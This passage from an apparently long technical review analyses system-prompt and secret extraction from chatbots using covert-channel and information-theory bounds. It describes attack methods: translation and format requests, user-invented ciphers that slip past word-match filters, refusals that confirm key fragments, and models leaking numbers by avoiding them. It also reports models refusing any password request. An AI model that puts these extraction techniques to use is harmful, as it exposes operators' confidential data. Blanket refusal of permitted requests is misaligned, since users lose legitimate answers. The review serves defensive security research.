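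A model that kept the code secret may still leak it to someone else. Serpa and colleagues say that a failed capture shows only that their attempts failed. The 601 conversations covered 51 models, or about twelve each. If a model leaked the code in one conversation out of ten, and the conversations were independent, it would still get through twelve without a leak 28% of the time. An attacker with thousands of attempts would probably succeed.

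GPT-5 Mini kept the code secret throughout Nevan's tests. In *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) had human testers adapt their attacks to the model, and it obeyed the higher-ranked instruction only 63.8% of the time. Their tests covered many kinds of conflict besides secrets, so this is not a leak rate, but it suggests that people with time to experiment could find weaknesses that Nevan's agent missed.

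A model can also disclose much of its system prompt without revealing an exact string. When Zheng and colleagues ran their agent against 41 commercial models, only one, Grok, supplied actual prompt text. The agent obtained a detailed description of specific rules from 29% of the models, and only a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless from 68%. The detailed descriptions might matter to an operator worried about a rival copying its policies, but they would not expose a key stored in the prompt.

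Their main result, successful extraction from all 41 models, is less convincing. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers. A model that invented the same plausible instructions each time would pass this test, and 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. Consistency did closely track accuracy when the researchers knew the real prompt, and their version of Grok's instructions scored 0.89 for similarity with the official text. These checks support the method, but most of the 41 prompts have no public original to compare with.

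### Failing to recognise a conflict, or ranking it wrongly

A model can refuse to translate its instructions into French only if it detects that the translation would reveal the secret and puts the operator's order above the user's request. Researchers disagree about which of these steps usually fails.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the success of format and translation requests to the model's failure to recognise the conflict. They follow a 2023 analysis by Wei and colleagues, which used the term "mismatched generalisation" for models learning to refuse requests in familiar forms but not the same requests in unfamiliar ones. This explanation fits the wide differences between formats in Sahu and colleagues' results, because a model that simply ranked users above operators should give up its prompt about as readily in JSON as in YAML. However, the explanation does not predict which formats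 will work, and JSON is a familiar format.

Serpa and colleagues blame the ranking of instructions, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) likewise treats unauthorised extraction as a failure of the instruction hierarchy. Nevan provides some support for this view. Its system prompt explicitly banned translation, and the French request mentioned the secret code, so the connection was hard to miss. Claude Opus 4.8 translated its instructions into Turkish, code included, then added a note saying that these instructions forbade sharing the code. It explained that it had shown the code because the user had asked it to rewrite the message. A model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, but this model had the information it needed to recognise the conflict.

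Guo and colleagues give an exact version of the ranking rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies. Going from the highest-ranked role to the lowest, let *C*ᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. Then

> *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction unless doing so would break a higher-ranked one. Suppose the operator forbids revealing a key and the user asks for the complete instructions in TOML. No reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request. If the user would accept a file without the key, the model should supply one, because the operator prohibited only revealing the key. Sahu and colleagues' judge could count that file as a leak even though the model ranked its instructions correctly.

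OpenAI's researchers then trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the rule. An attacker model wrote user messages that conflicted with higher-ranked instructions, such as an order to keep a PIN secret, and a short program checked whether the reply obeyed the higher-ranked instructions. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers. The model also improved against kinds of attack that the training had not included, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of suspicious phrases.

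This still does not settle whether the weak point is recognition or ranking, because the training showed the model thousands of ways to phrase a conflicting request and could have improved its recognition of conflicts as well as its ranking. The same problem affects Sahu and colleagues' rewritten prompts, which both described more kinds of forbidden disclosure and gave secrecy a higher priority. Testing these changes separately would help. The weak point would be recognition if most of the effect came from describing the forbidden disclosures, or ranking if it came from stating the priority.

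A model can protect every password by refusing any request that mentions one. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues also included training cases in which the system prompt said that the password was not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. The trained model handled these cases well, but in ordinary conversation its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71% before training.

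Some of Nevan's captures fit neither explanation. In at least five of the seventeen examples that Serpa and colleagues published, the model refused the request but disclosed the code while refusing. GPT-5 Nano replied that it could not reveal the secret code and then stated the code in the same sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the request as an attempt at manipulation, but quoted the code while reasoning about this in its reply. Serpa and colleagues treat every capture as evidence that a model ranked a user's request above its system prompt, but both of these models recognised the conflict and sided with the operator. The code leaked because they were writing about a secret in a reply that the user could read.

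## How many bits a permitted output format can carry

Lampson could roughly estimate how much a restricted bill might leak because the number of possible bills limits how much information each bill can carry. Similarly, a chatbot operator who allows only certain replies can calculate in advance the most that each reply could disclose, whatever encoding the user asks for.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

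The calculation uses three quantities from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a secret. If the secret *S* takes each value *s* with probability *p*(*s*), its entropy in bits is

> *H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*).

A secret with two equally likely values has an entropy of one bit, and a secret with 1,024 equally likely values has ten. The entropy is lower when some values are more likely than others. Suppose an assistant's limit for approving refunds is either £100 or £200. The entropy is 1 bit for a user who thinks both limits are equally likely, but 0.47 bits for a user who is already 90% sure that the limit is £100.

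Mutual information measures how much a reply *R* reduces this uncertainty on average:

> *I*(*S*; *R*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *R*),

where *H*(*S* | *R*) is the average entropy that remains once the user has seen the reply. Suppose the user asks whether the limit is £200, and the model answers wrongly one time in ten. A user who started with even odds ends up 90% sure. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the answer supplied 0.53. The same answer gives only 0.21 bits to the user who was already 90% sure of £100.

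Capacity is the largest mutual information a channel can achieve over all frequencies of its inputs. For this unreliable answer it is 0.53 bits, reached when the two inputs are equally common. Shannon proved that, using a good enough code, a sender and receiver can get arbitrarily close to capacity while making errors as rare as they like. A thousand such answers could carry about 530 bits almost without error, even though around a hundred would be wrong.

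### The ceiling for one reply

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *S*). The second term cannot be negative. The first is largest when all the permitted replies are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. If the format permits *M* replies,

> *I*(*S*; *R*) ≤ *H*(*R*) ≤ log₂ *M*.

A conversation of *n* replies can produce at most *Mⁿ* different sequences of replies, so it can carry at most *n* log₂ *M* bits. This holds even if the user chooses each question after reading the previous answers.

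A yes-or-no format permits two replies, so it carries at most 1 bit per reply. A format with five permitted replies, such as a rating from one to five, carries at most 2.3 bits. If the model writes 500 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 200,000, each token can carry up to log₂ 200,000, or 17.6 bits, and the whole reply can carry about 8,800 bits. Also permitting shorter replies makes almost no difference, because full-length sequences vastly outnumber all shorter ones combined.

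*M* must count every reply the user can tell apart. If a yes-or-no assistant may also decline to answer, it has three possible replies and can carry at most 1.6 bits. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" mean the same thing but count separately unless software converts them to one form. The calculation leaves out any information carried by the time a reply takes.

This ceiling measures what the format can carry and is little help in predicting how any particular model behaves. A model that answers "no" to every question about its key discloses nothing, although the format allows one bit per answer. In free text, a model can write thousands of harmless words, or it can print the key in one line, using only a small part of the 8,800 bits.

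### A random key and a page of English

The secret code in Serpa and colleagues' Nevan campaign had 16 characters, each a digit, a capital letter or a lowercase letter. There are 62 such characters, so a random code has an entropy of 16 × log₂ 62, or 95.3 bits. A user who can get only truthful yes-or-no answers needs at least 96 of them to be certain of the code. After 95 perfectly chosen questions, the user would name the right code 83% of the time.

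*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) derives the same kind of limit. If each answer leaks at most *b* bits, a user needs at least *H*(*S*)/*b* answers to remove nearly all the uncertainty about a secret *S*. In one of the paper's case studies, an attacker recovered an *n*-bit secret, such as an access key, more than 99% of the time with about *n* yes-or-no questions. An attacker can therefore come close to the limit when the model answers the questions.

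A secret's entropy depends on how someone chose it, not on its length. "violet-orbit-grapes-7421" has 24 characters. If its author picked each word at random from a list of 2,000 and added four random digits, its entropy is only 46 bits for a user who knows the list and the pattern. Entropy can also measure a partial leak. The Nevan reply that gave the code entirely in capitals left 14 bits of uncertainty, one for each letter, so it disclosed about 81 of the 95 bits.

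A page of English has far fewer plausible versions than a page of random letters, because a reader can often predict what comes next. Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess a text letter by letter and counting their guesses. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives his results as a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.3 bits per character. In 1978, Cover and King had people gamble on the next letter instead, which lowered the upper bound slightly, to 1.25.

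By Shannon's bounds, a page of 3,000 characters contains between 1,800 and 3,900 bits. A system prompt of that length might contain fewer, since many share stock phrases. The table shows the smallest number of replies that could carry each secret in full.

| Output format | Ceiling per reply | Random 16-character key | Page of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 96 replies | 1,800–3,900 replies |
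| Menu of five values | 2.3 bits | 42 replies | 776–1,680 replies |
| 500 free tokens | about 8,800 bits | 1 reply | 1 reply |

The entropy of English also indicates how much a model could hide in normal prose. Most of the possible 500-token sequences are gibberish that anyone would notice. The estimates suggest that a reply of about 2,000 characters in ordinary English has room for roughly 1,200 to 2,600 bits. Requiring natural prose would therefore remove most of the 8,800 bits but still leave room for a dozen keys.

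### How fast is too fast

Operating-system designers usually stated capacity in bits per second. The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes any rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, but advises that a system should, wherever possible, be able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

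| Rate | Time to leak the key | Time to leak the page |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 1 second | 18–39 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 95 seconds | 30–65 minutes |
| 0.1 bits per second | 16 minutes | 5–11 hours |

A channel running at the acceptable rate can therefore leak a key in under two minutes. Millen made the same objection with a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at one bit per second. He also noted that the thresholds were only guidelines and that the terminals in question were teletypes. Some hardware channels he considered nearly unavoidable already carried thousands of bits per second.

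The Orange Book's rates apply to covert channels, so they are only a point of comparison for a chatbot's replies. A user who gets a yes-or-no answer every ten seconds receives at most 0.1 bits per second, which is the audit threshold. A model that writes 500 unconstrained tokens in ten seconds can send at most 880 bits per second.

### The small message criterion

A channel's rate is a poor measure of its danger when the secret is short. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) showed this in *Covert Channels* with a channel that has zero capacity but carries one bit without error each time someone uses it. The first use takes one clock tick and each later use takes twice as long as the one before, so *n* uses carry *n* bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. Capacity is the long-run rate, and *n*/(2ⁿ − 1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

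This channel has zero capacity, but it still delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. Zero is a fair description for long messages, since a 96-bit key would take about 8 × 10²⁸ ticks. But Moskowitz and Kang also mention a channel that transmits 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, and it could leak the whole key in that first tick.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed to supplement capacity with a small message criterion, which states how much leakage of a short message is acceptable. It covers the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to get through, and the fidelity with which it arrives. For example, an operator might decide that no user should be able to learn ten bits of a key within a day with 90% accuracy. Moskowitz and Kang recommended no particular values, but they expected the criterion to be stricter for more sensitive messages.

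Fidelity matters because a damaged copy can be almost as useful as a perfect one. Someone who has learned 60 bits of the 95-bit key has only about 40 billion candidates left, and a computer could try them all.

### Measuring bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied how the number of queries needed in real attacks on language models depends on the information in each response. They tested seven models and three kinds of attack, including system-prompt extraction. An extraction counted as successful when the recovered text scored at least 0.80 against the real system prompt on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. They limited each attack to 2,000 queries.

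In the most restrictive setting, the attacker saw only the model's answer. In the others, the attacker also saw the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's written reasoning, or both. Some attacks were adaptive, using each response to improve the next request. The others paraphrased the original request until one version worked.

Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Seeing the probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin also trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information in each setting. When they plotted the number of queries against this estimate on logarithmic scales, the adaptive attacks fell along lines with slopes between −0.97 and −1.03, so doubling the information per response halved the number of queries. For the attacks that only paraphrased,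 the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, presumably because these attacks did not use what the responses revealed.

The estimates measure how many bits a response reveals about whether the attack worked, not how many bits of the system prompt it reveals. The outcome is recorded as a success label, and a label with two values has at most one bit of entropy. A reply that prints a full page of instructions may therefore disclose thousands of bits of text but count for at most one bit on this scale.

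### A lower bound that is too high

Kaneko and Baldwin explain the pattern with a theorem. If *I* is the most information a single response can supply and *ε* is the error rate the attacker will tolerate, they state that the number of queries *N* must satisfy

> *N* ≥ log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*.

This cannot be right for a truthful yes-or-no answer. Suppose the refund limit is £100 or £200 with equal probability, and the model always answers correctly. One response supplies one bit, which is enough for the attacker to know the limit for certain. Yet the formula requires 7 queries for an error rate of 1%, 10 for 0.1% and 20 for one in a million, and the number grows without bound as the tolerated error shrinks.

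The formula also fails when answers are unreliable. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, it supplies 0.53 bits, and the formula requires 13 queries for a 1% error rate. But an attacker who asks five times and takes the majority answer is wrong only 0.9% of the time.

The mistake is in the proof's use of Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors to missing information. The inequality implies that an attacker must receive at least the secret's entropy minus an allowance for the errors the attacker will accept. The proof derives an upper limit on this allowance and then treats that limit as the amount of information the attacker must receive.

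Their paper also contains a sound version for secrets with many possible values. If the secret has *K* equally likely values,

> *N* ≥ ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*.

For the 16-character key and an error rate of 1%, this gives a minimum of 94 truthful yes-or-no answers, close to the 96 that remove all doubt. If one answer in ten is wrong, the minimum rises to 176. For the refund limit, the result is negative, so it correctly requires nothing beyond the single query.

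For large *K*, Kaneko and Baldwin simplify this bound back to log₂(1/*ε*)/*I*. In that case the short formula is true but weak, because it no longer depends on the length of the secret. It gives the same 7 yes-or-no answers for a four-digit PIN, a 16-character key and a page of instructions.

Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments do not depend on the theorem. The number of queries fell in proportion to the estimated information. No adaptive attack did better than the formula allows, and they also took this as support for the theorem, but it shows only that those attacks were less efficient than a well-chosen series of questions.

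### Leaking a number by avoiding it

A model can disclose information about a secret without writing it down. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number to protect and made harmless requests, such as one for a list of numbers of the same length. All eight refused every direct request for the secret, but most also avoided the secret number in their lists, which revealed it.

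Suppose an idealised model picks two-digit numbers at random but never picks the secret one. After a thousand picks, every other number will almost certainly have appeared, so the missing number is the secret. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, so Fairoze and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each model on secrets they had chosen themselves. The attacker has to know how long the secret is and which model holds it.

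A random two-digit number has 6.64 bits of entropy. The table shows the decoder's remaining uncertainty for each model, using the type of request that revealed the most.

| Model | Uncertainty left | Information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 bits | 0.12 bits |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 bits | 0.02 bits |

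All these models could reply in free text, which can carry up to thousands of bits. Two revealed most of the secret and two almost none, so the output format alone is a poor guide to how much a model will disclose. The table probably understates the leak from Claude Opus 4.6. The best decoder identified the model's number every time but assigned some probability to wrong answers, which raises the measured uncertainty.

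Longer secrets were harder to recover. The decoders recovered 82% of four-digit numbers exactly from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. For eight-digit numbers, they recovered at most 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Open-ended writing tasks revealed almost nothing. The experiment did not include random strings of letters and digits, which a model would hardly ever produce by chance and so has little opportunity to avoid.

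Stronger secrecy orders made this leak worse in some models. When Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a short instruction to protect the number, their decoder did no better than chance. With a long, emphatic policy, it recovered 64% of the digits. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. Detailed secrecy rules reduced direct disclosure in Sahu and colleagues' tests, but an operator who adopts them may increase this leak.

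### Refusal as a noisy channel

A refusal can reveal a fragment of a key in much the same way. In a side experiment to the Nevan campaign, Serpa and colleagues asked three models to repeat lists of random three-character strings. They sent each model 20 lists in which one string was the first three characters of the secret code, and 20 lists without that string.

| Model | Refusals without the fragment | Refusals with the fragment |
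|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Repeating the list would have disclosed nothing, because the user had typed every string in it. But a refusal that occurs only when the list contains the fragment confirms that the fragment is genuine. The system prompt had told the models not to confirm or deny guesses. MiMo sometimes also explained that one item overlapped with information it had to keep confidential.

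The results for MiMo and DeepSeek resemble a Z-channel, in which noise affects only one of two inputs. In the refusal experiment, a list without the fragment always produced a normal reply, while a list with it produced a refusal only some of the time. Moskowitz and Kang analysed such a channel in a database where a change goes through only if every user with a copy agrees. A malicious program can always signal a 1 by voting against the change, but when it signals a 0 by voting in favour, someone else may vote against and spoil the signal.

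Let *q* be the probability of a refusal when the fragment is present, and *a* the share of lists that contain it. Write *h*(*x*) for the entropy of an event with probability *x*. Each list then gives the user

> *I* = *h*(*aq*) − *a* *h*(*q*)

bits about whether the fragment was there. The first term is the entropy of the model's response, and the second is the part of it that comes from the model's inconsistency. Choosing the best value of *a* gives the capacity:

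> *C* = log₂(1 + *q*(1 − *q*)^((1 − *q*)/*q*)).

For MiMo, *q* is 0.4 and the capacity is about 0.25 bits per use. For DeepSeek, *q* is 0.5 and the capacity is about 0.32. If users could reach these rates, they would need about 390 lists to learn the whole key from MiMo and about 300 from DeepSeek.

In practice, users would learn much less from each list. Capacity assumes a sender who controls the input, and reaching it here would require the fragment to appear in about 40% of the lists. Users don't know the fragment, so they can't choose when to include it. There are 238,328 possible three-character strings, and only one matches the start of the code. At DeepSeek's refusal rate, a single random guess yields about 0.00004 bits on average. Longer lists would match more often, but a 40% chance of a match would take about 95,000 strings in one message, and nobody has tested whether the models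 would react to the fragment in a list that long.

The test is much more useful to someone who already suspects a particular fragment, perhaps from an old copy of the system prompt. If DeepSeek's responses are independent, a correct fragment would get through seven lists without a refusal less than 1% of the time. For MiMo the figure is about 3%.

Twenty probes are enough to show that the fragment had an effect. If it made no difference to MiMo, all eight refusals would fall among the 20 lists containing it in only about one in 600 such experiments. Twenty probes are too few to establish the capacity, however. Serpa and colleagues reported no confidence intervals, but the standard 95% interval for MiMo's refusal rate is 19% to 64%, which gives a capacity of 0.11 to 0.44 bits. For DeepSeek, the interval is 27% to 73%, or 0.16 to 0.53 bits. All the probes used the same fragment of the same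 code.

The zero refusal counts are uncertain too. A model that refused 14% of the time would still get through 20 probes without a refusal about once in 20 experiments, so Gemini may have a weaker form of the same leak. The counts for lists without the fragment are uncertain for the same reason. If MiMo and DeepSeek refused 14% of those lists, their capacities would drop to about 0.06 and 0.11 bits, because a refusal would no longer prove that the fragment was there. MiMo gave similar false alarms on 3 of 20 lists that contained the fragment with its capital letter made lowercase, a version that is not part of the code.

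## Encodings that are made up during the conversation

The ceiling on what a reply can carry holds for every encoding, but for free text it is far too high to protect a key. An operator who allows free text therefore has to catch leaks by recognising them, and a user can invent a new way of writing the key in the same message that asks for it. This suggests an argument that Lampson's analysis cannot work for chatbots:

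1. Confining a program requires listing every channel through which it could leak and blocking each one.
2. A user can define a new encoding in any message, so the list of encodings has no end.
3. Nobody can therefore complete the analysis.

The second step takes little effort, as a toy code shows. Suppose a system prompt contains the secret word "owl". The user asks the model to move the first letter of the word forward by 5 places in the alphabet, the second by 8 and the third by 15, returning to A after Z. The model replies "tea", and the user moves each letter back to get "owl". If the secret had been "fox", the reply would have been "kwm".

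There are 26³, or 17,576, ways to choose the three numbers, and the user can pick new ones in every message. With 14, 16 and 3, for example, "tea" stands for "fox". Every three-letter word becomes "tea" under exactly one choice of numbers, so someone who sees only the reply can't tell which word is the secret. The user could instead ask for a shopping list whose quantities give the letters' positions in the alphabet, such as 15 apples, 23 pears and 12 plums for "owl".

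### Why the bound survives

The argument moves from channels to encodings, but Lampson asked only for a list of channels. The alphabet code, the shopping list and any other code the user asks the model to use in its answer all go through one channel, the reply, so an analyst who has listed the reply has covered them all.

The capacity calculation doesn't require a list of codes either, because capacity is the maximum over all encodings. A reply of three lowercase letters can carry at most log₂ 17,576, or 14.1 bits. The number of one-to-one codes for three-letter strings has about 67,000 digits, but none of these codes can exceed that limit. Schroeder de Witt makes the same point in general terms: "Classical confinement already permits arbitrary coding schemes".

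The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. But because users can invent codes, it is hard to recognise protected content in a reply and to predict how readily the model will include it.

Lampson's method, masking, blocks every code at once. A chatbot's operator can't use masking because the model has to write the reply. The operator can instead filter replies for the secret, but a filter works only on codes it can decode.

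### A code that comes from the receiver

In the file-lock example, the service and its owner's program both contain the signalling rules before either runs. The model in the toy example has no encoding until the user describes one.

| | Program planted by its owner | Chatbot questioned by a user |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the code? | The program's author, in advance | The user, during the conversation |
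| Can the code change after a failure? | Only if new instructions can reach the program | Yes, in the next message |
| Can the defender see the code? | Only by examining the program | Usually, in the user's message |
| Does the sender apply it correctly? | Yes, if its author tested it | It depends on the model and the code |
| Does the sender cooperate? | Yes, by design | Sometimes |

Lampson wanted to confine any program, so he could assume that the program would cooperate fully in leaking data and didn't need to predict its behavior. An operator who assumes the same of a chatbot can estimate only the most that its output format could leak. Any lower estimate has to come from tests, which cover only the codes that someone thought to try. Results for one format may be of little use in predicting results for another, as Sahu and colleagues' figures for TOML and JSON showed.

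Attempts to use new codes on the same model are probably far from independent. If each code had an independent 5% chance of working, a user would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. The roughly 2,700 follow-up conversations with resistant models in the Nevan campaign would then have produced about 135 captures instead of one.

One explanation is that these models recognised requests for the secret by their purpose, and so refused them whatever form they took. The training by Guo and colleagues is encouraging for the same reason, because it also helped against unfamiliar attacks. An operator may therefore learn more about the risk of an untested code from how the model handles secrets in general than from the details of the code. However, this evidence shows only how a model tends to behave and, unlike a limit on capacity, guarantees nothing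 about the next message.

### Five words in a row

The simplest filter searches the model's output for words from the system prompt. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested one that sent the user an empty reply whenever the output shared five consecutive words with the prompt.

They first measured extraction without a filter on 11 models, using prompts from three collections. For most models they sent 105 differently worded requests per prompt, and a second model chose the reply most likely to be genuine. They counted a prompt as extracted if the chosen reply contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. They extracted 68% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. The filter reduced the rate to zero for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open chat model, because the requests relied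 on the model repeating the prompt word for word.

The researchers then asked three other models to transform the text as they wrote it, using one of two rules. The first put a special symbol between the words, which broke up every run of five words. The second was a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same distance along the alphabet. The table gives averages over the three collections.

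| Model | Extracted without a filter | Extracted despite the filter, using transformed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna 33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 2 chat 70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

Most of the successes came from the added symbols, a trivial code, because none of the three models could apply the cipher effectively. A model's inability to handle the harder code therefore offered little protection.

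Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito concluded that more capable models have a larger attack surface because they can follow more kinds of instruction for altering their output. The table fits this view, but it compares only three models, which come from different families and differ in more than size. The experiment left out the models whose extraction rates the filter had cut to zero, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4 would have leaked in transformed text. The models in the main experiments also weren't told to keep their prompts secret. If the filter tests used the same setup, they measured the models' ability to follow the code, not their willingness to do so.

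Commercial products did have such orders, and a foreign language was enough to get around them. Bing's chatbot revealed its system prompt in Japanese after the same request had failed in English. The researchers thought a filter was probably blocking the English text. They also obtained instructions from Claude 3 Sonnet in French and translated them back into English. The result closely matched the version Anthropic had published, apart from three missing sentences and one extra. Requests in several languages gave the same text, so Anthropic may have changed the prompt since publishing it.

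Later researchers have used the five-word filter as a baseline. *PSM* (2025), which describes a way to rewrite system prompts so they leak less, includes the filter in its comparisons and notes that such filters fail when an attacker asks for a paraphrase or a translation.

An operator can improve the filter by having it remove symbols, decode Base64 and translate every reply into English before comparing the words. These steps are worthwhile because many users will try well-known encodings first. But each step handles only a code the filter's designer anticipated, and Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito write that "the space of such manipulations is vast".

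### Judging replies by their meaning

A filter could also use a language model to judge what a reply means. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, tried to prove that no such filter can work. They were mainly concerned with dangerous content such as malicious software, but the proof applies equally to a secret in a system prompt. It rests on three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, every reversible encoding of it is also forbidden when the recipient knows how to decode it.
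2. The model can apply any transformation that the user describes.
3. The filter sees only the reply and does not know which encodings the user can reverse.

The filter must then permit every possible reply or none. Suppose it forbids "owl" and permits "tea". Some reversible code turns "owl" into "tea". The model may have used that code (second premise), and the filter cannot rule out that the user knows how to reverse it (third premise). The first premise would then require the filter to forbid "tea", which contradicts the assumption that the filter permits it. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of forbidden and permitted replies.

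The first premise is hard to dispute, and it matches Sabelfeld and Sands's view of reversible transformations. But it implies that whether a reply discloses the secret depends on who receives it. "Tea" discloses the secret to a user who chose the numbers 5, 8 and 15, and nothing to anyone else.

The third premise, as the proof uses it, is much more demanding, because it requires the filter to block any reply from which the user might decode a secret, however unlikely that is. Such a filter would have to block the word "tea" in an answer about hot drinks. A practical filter can estimate how likely a hidden message is and accept some mistakes. The proof rules out a filter that is always right, but it does not establish how well a fallible one could do. Most replies in made-up ciphers look more like "kwm" than "tea", so even a filter that cannot decode them can flag them as suspicious.

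Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover a filter that also reads the user's messages. In the toy example, this filter would read the three numbers, reverse the shifts and find "owl". They argue that inspecting requests is also limited, because a user can describe a code as a computer program. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real machines, which have limited memory. An operator could also run the program and look at the result.

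Cryptography raises a more serious difficulty in principle, because two parties can agree on a secret key through messages that anyone can read. A model and a user might then exchange text that a reader of the whole conversation could not decode. The model would have to do the arithmetic correctly and keep its part of the calculation hidden. But the operator runs the model and may be able to see the intermediate steps, which an ordinary eavesdropper cannot.

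The proof also leaves out methods that examine the model's internal activity instead of its text, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which is unrelated to the caching study of the same name, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues trained such a detector on eight kinds of encoding. It usually recognised a ninth kind it had never seen, while a statistical check on the text did little better than chance. They tested only fairly small open models, and the detector raised false alarms on between 0% and 100% of harmless encoding tasks, depending on the model. Even so, the result suggests a defender may not need to know a code to notice that a model is using one.

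### From forbidden replies to a limited leak

Glukhov and colleagues extended their argument to any filter that lets through at least two different replies. A user can assign 0 to one reply and 1 to the other, then ask for the secret one bit at a time. They suggested limiting a model to a small set of approved templates, since the encrypted form of a secret would almost never match one. That stops the alphabet code, but users can still assign their own meanings to the templates. The protection then comes from the small number of possible replies, which limits the channel's capacity.

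In 2024 some of the same researchers gave up the idea of sorting replies into permitted and forbidden. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring how much a user learns from a whole series of replies, even if each one looks harmless. If the user gives the correct answer to a forbidden question probability *p* before the conversation and *q* after it, their measure of the leak is

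> *q* log₂(*q*/*p*)

when it is expressed in bits. The factor *q* in front gives more weight to leaks that leave the user confident. Probability increases ninefold when it goes from 10% to 90%, and also when it goes from 0.1% to 0.9%. The formula gives 2.85 bits for the first change and 0.03 for the second, because the user is still almost certainly wrong after the second.

For a random key, this weighting can be misleading. Someone who has learned 60 bits of Nevan's 95-bit code has about a one in 40 billion chance of guessing it, so the formula gives a leak of roughly a billionth of a bit. An operator protecting a key would do better to count the keys that are still possible.

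Glukhov and colleagues also described a defence that returns an empty reply with a probability that depends on how much the answer could reveal in the worst case. They proved that any defence that limits leakage in this way reduces usefulness, because honest users lose some answers too. Lampson's fallback of accepting some leakage involved a similar trade-off.

Unlike a filter that looks for content, a limit on information does not require the operator to know the encoding. A reply carries information about a key only if a different key would have changed the reply, or at least its probability. An operator could in principle test this by replacing the key in the system prompt with a dummy and running the same conversation again. If the user had asked for the alphabet code, the reply would change from "tea" to something else, and the operator would notice the difference. In practice, random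 variation between replies would make small differences hard to detect.

### Codes that models handle badly

The second premise of the 2023 proof is that a model can apply any code a user describes. This was plainly false when Glukhov and colleagues wrote it, and they noted that language models often make mistakes in arithmetic. The models that Sahu and colleagues tested in 2026 still had low leak rates in Base64 and Morse code, perhaps partly because they garbled the text.

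Models seem to handle familiar encodings much better than unfamiliar ones. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested whether models could decode sentences in which every letter had moved a fixed distance along the alphabet. Each prompt gave the distance and an example. The models had some success only with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common in web text. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 13 and none with any other. The same algorithm works for every shift, so these models were probably relying on examples they had seen in training. These tests covered decoding, but a model that leaks a secret has to encode it.

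A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did substantially better on many of the same tests, although it still performed better on common tasks than on rare ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether models can learn a code from the conversation itself. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced words with unrelated ones in ordinary classification tasks, so that "school" might always become "apple". Models did slightly but consistently better with reversible substitutions than with irreversible ones. Both kinds of text look equally odd, so the difference suggests that the models had worked out part of the code from the examples. In *EsoLang-Bench*, however, models that solved 85% to 95% of standard programming problems solved at most 11% in obscure programming languages, and adding examples to the request did not significantly improve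 their results.

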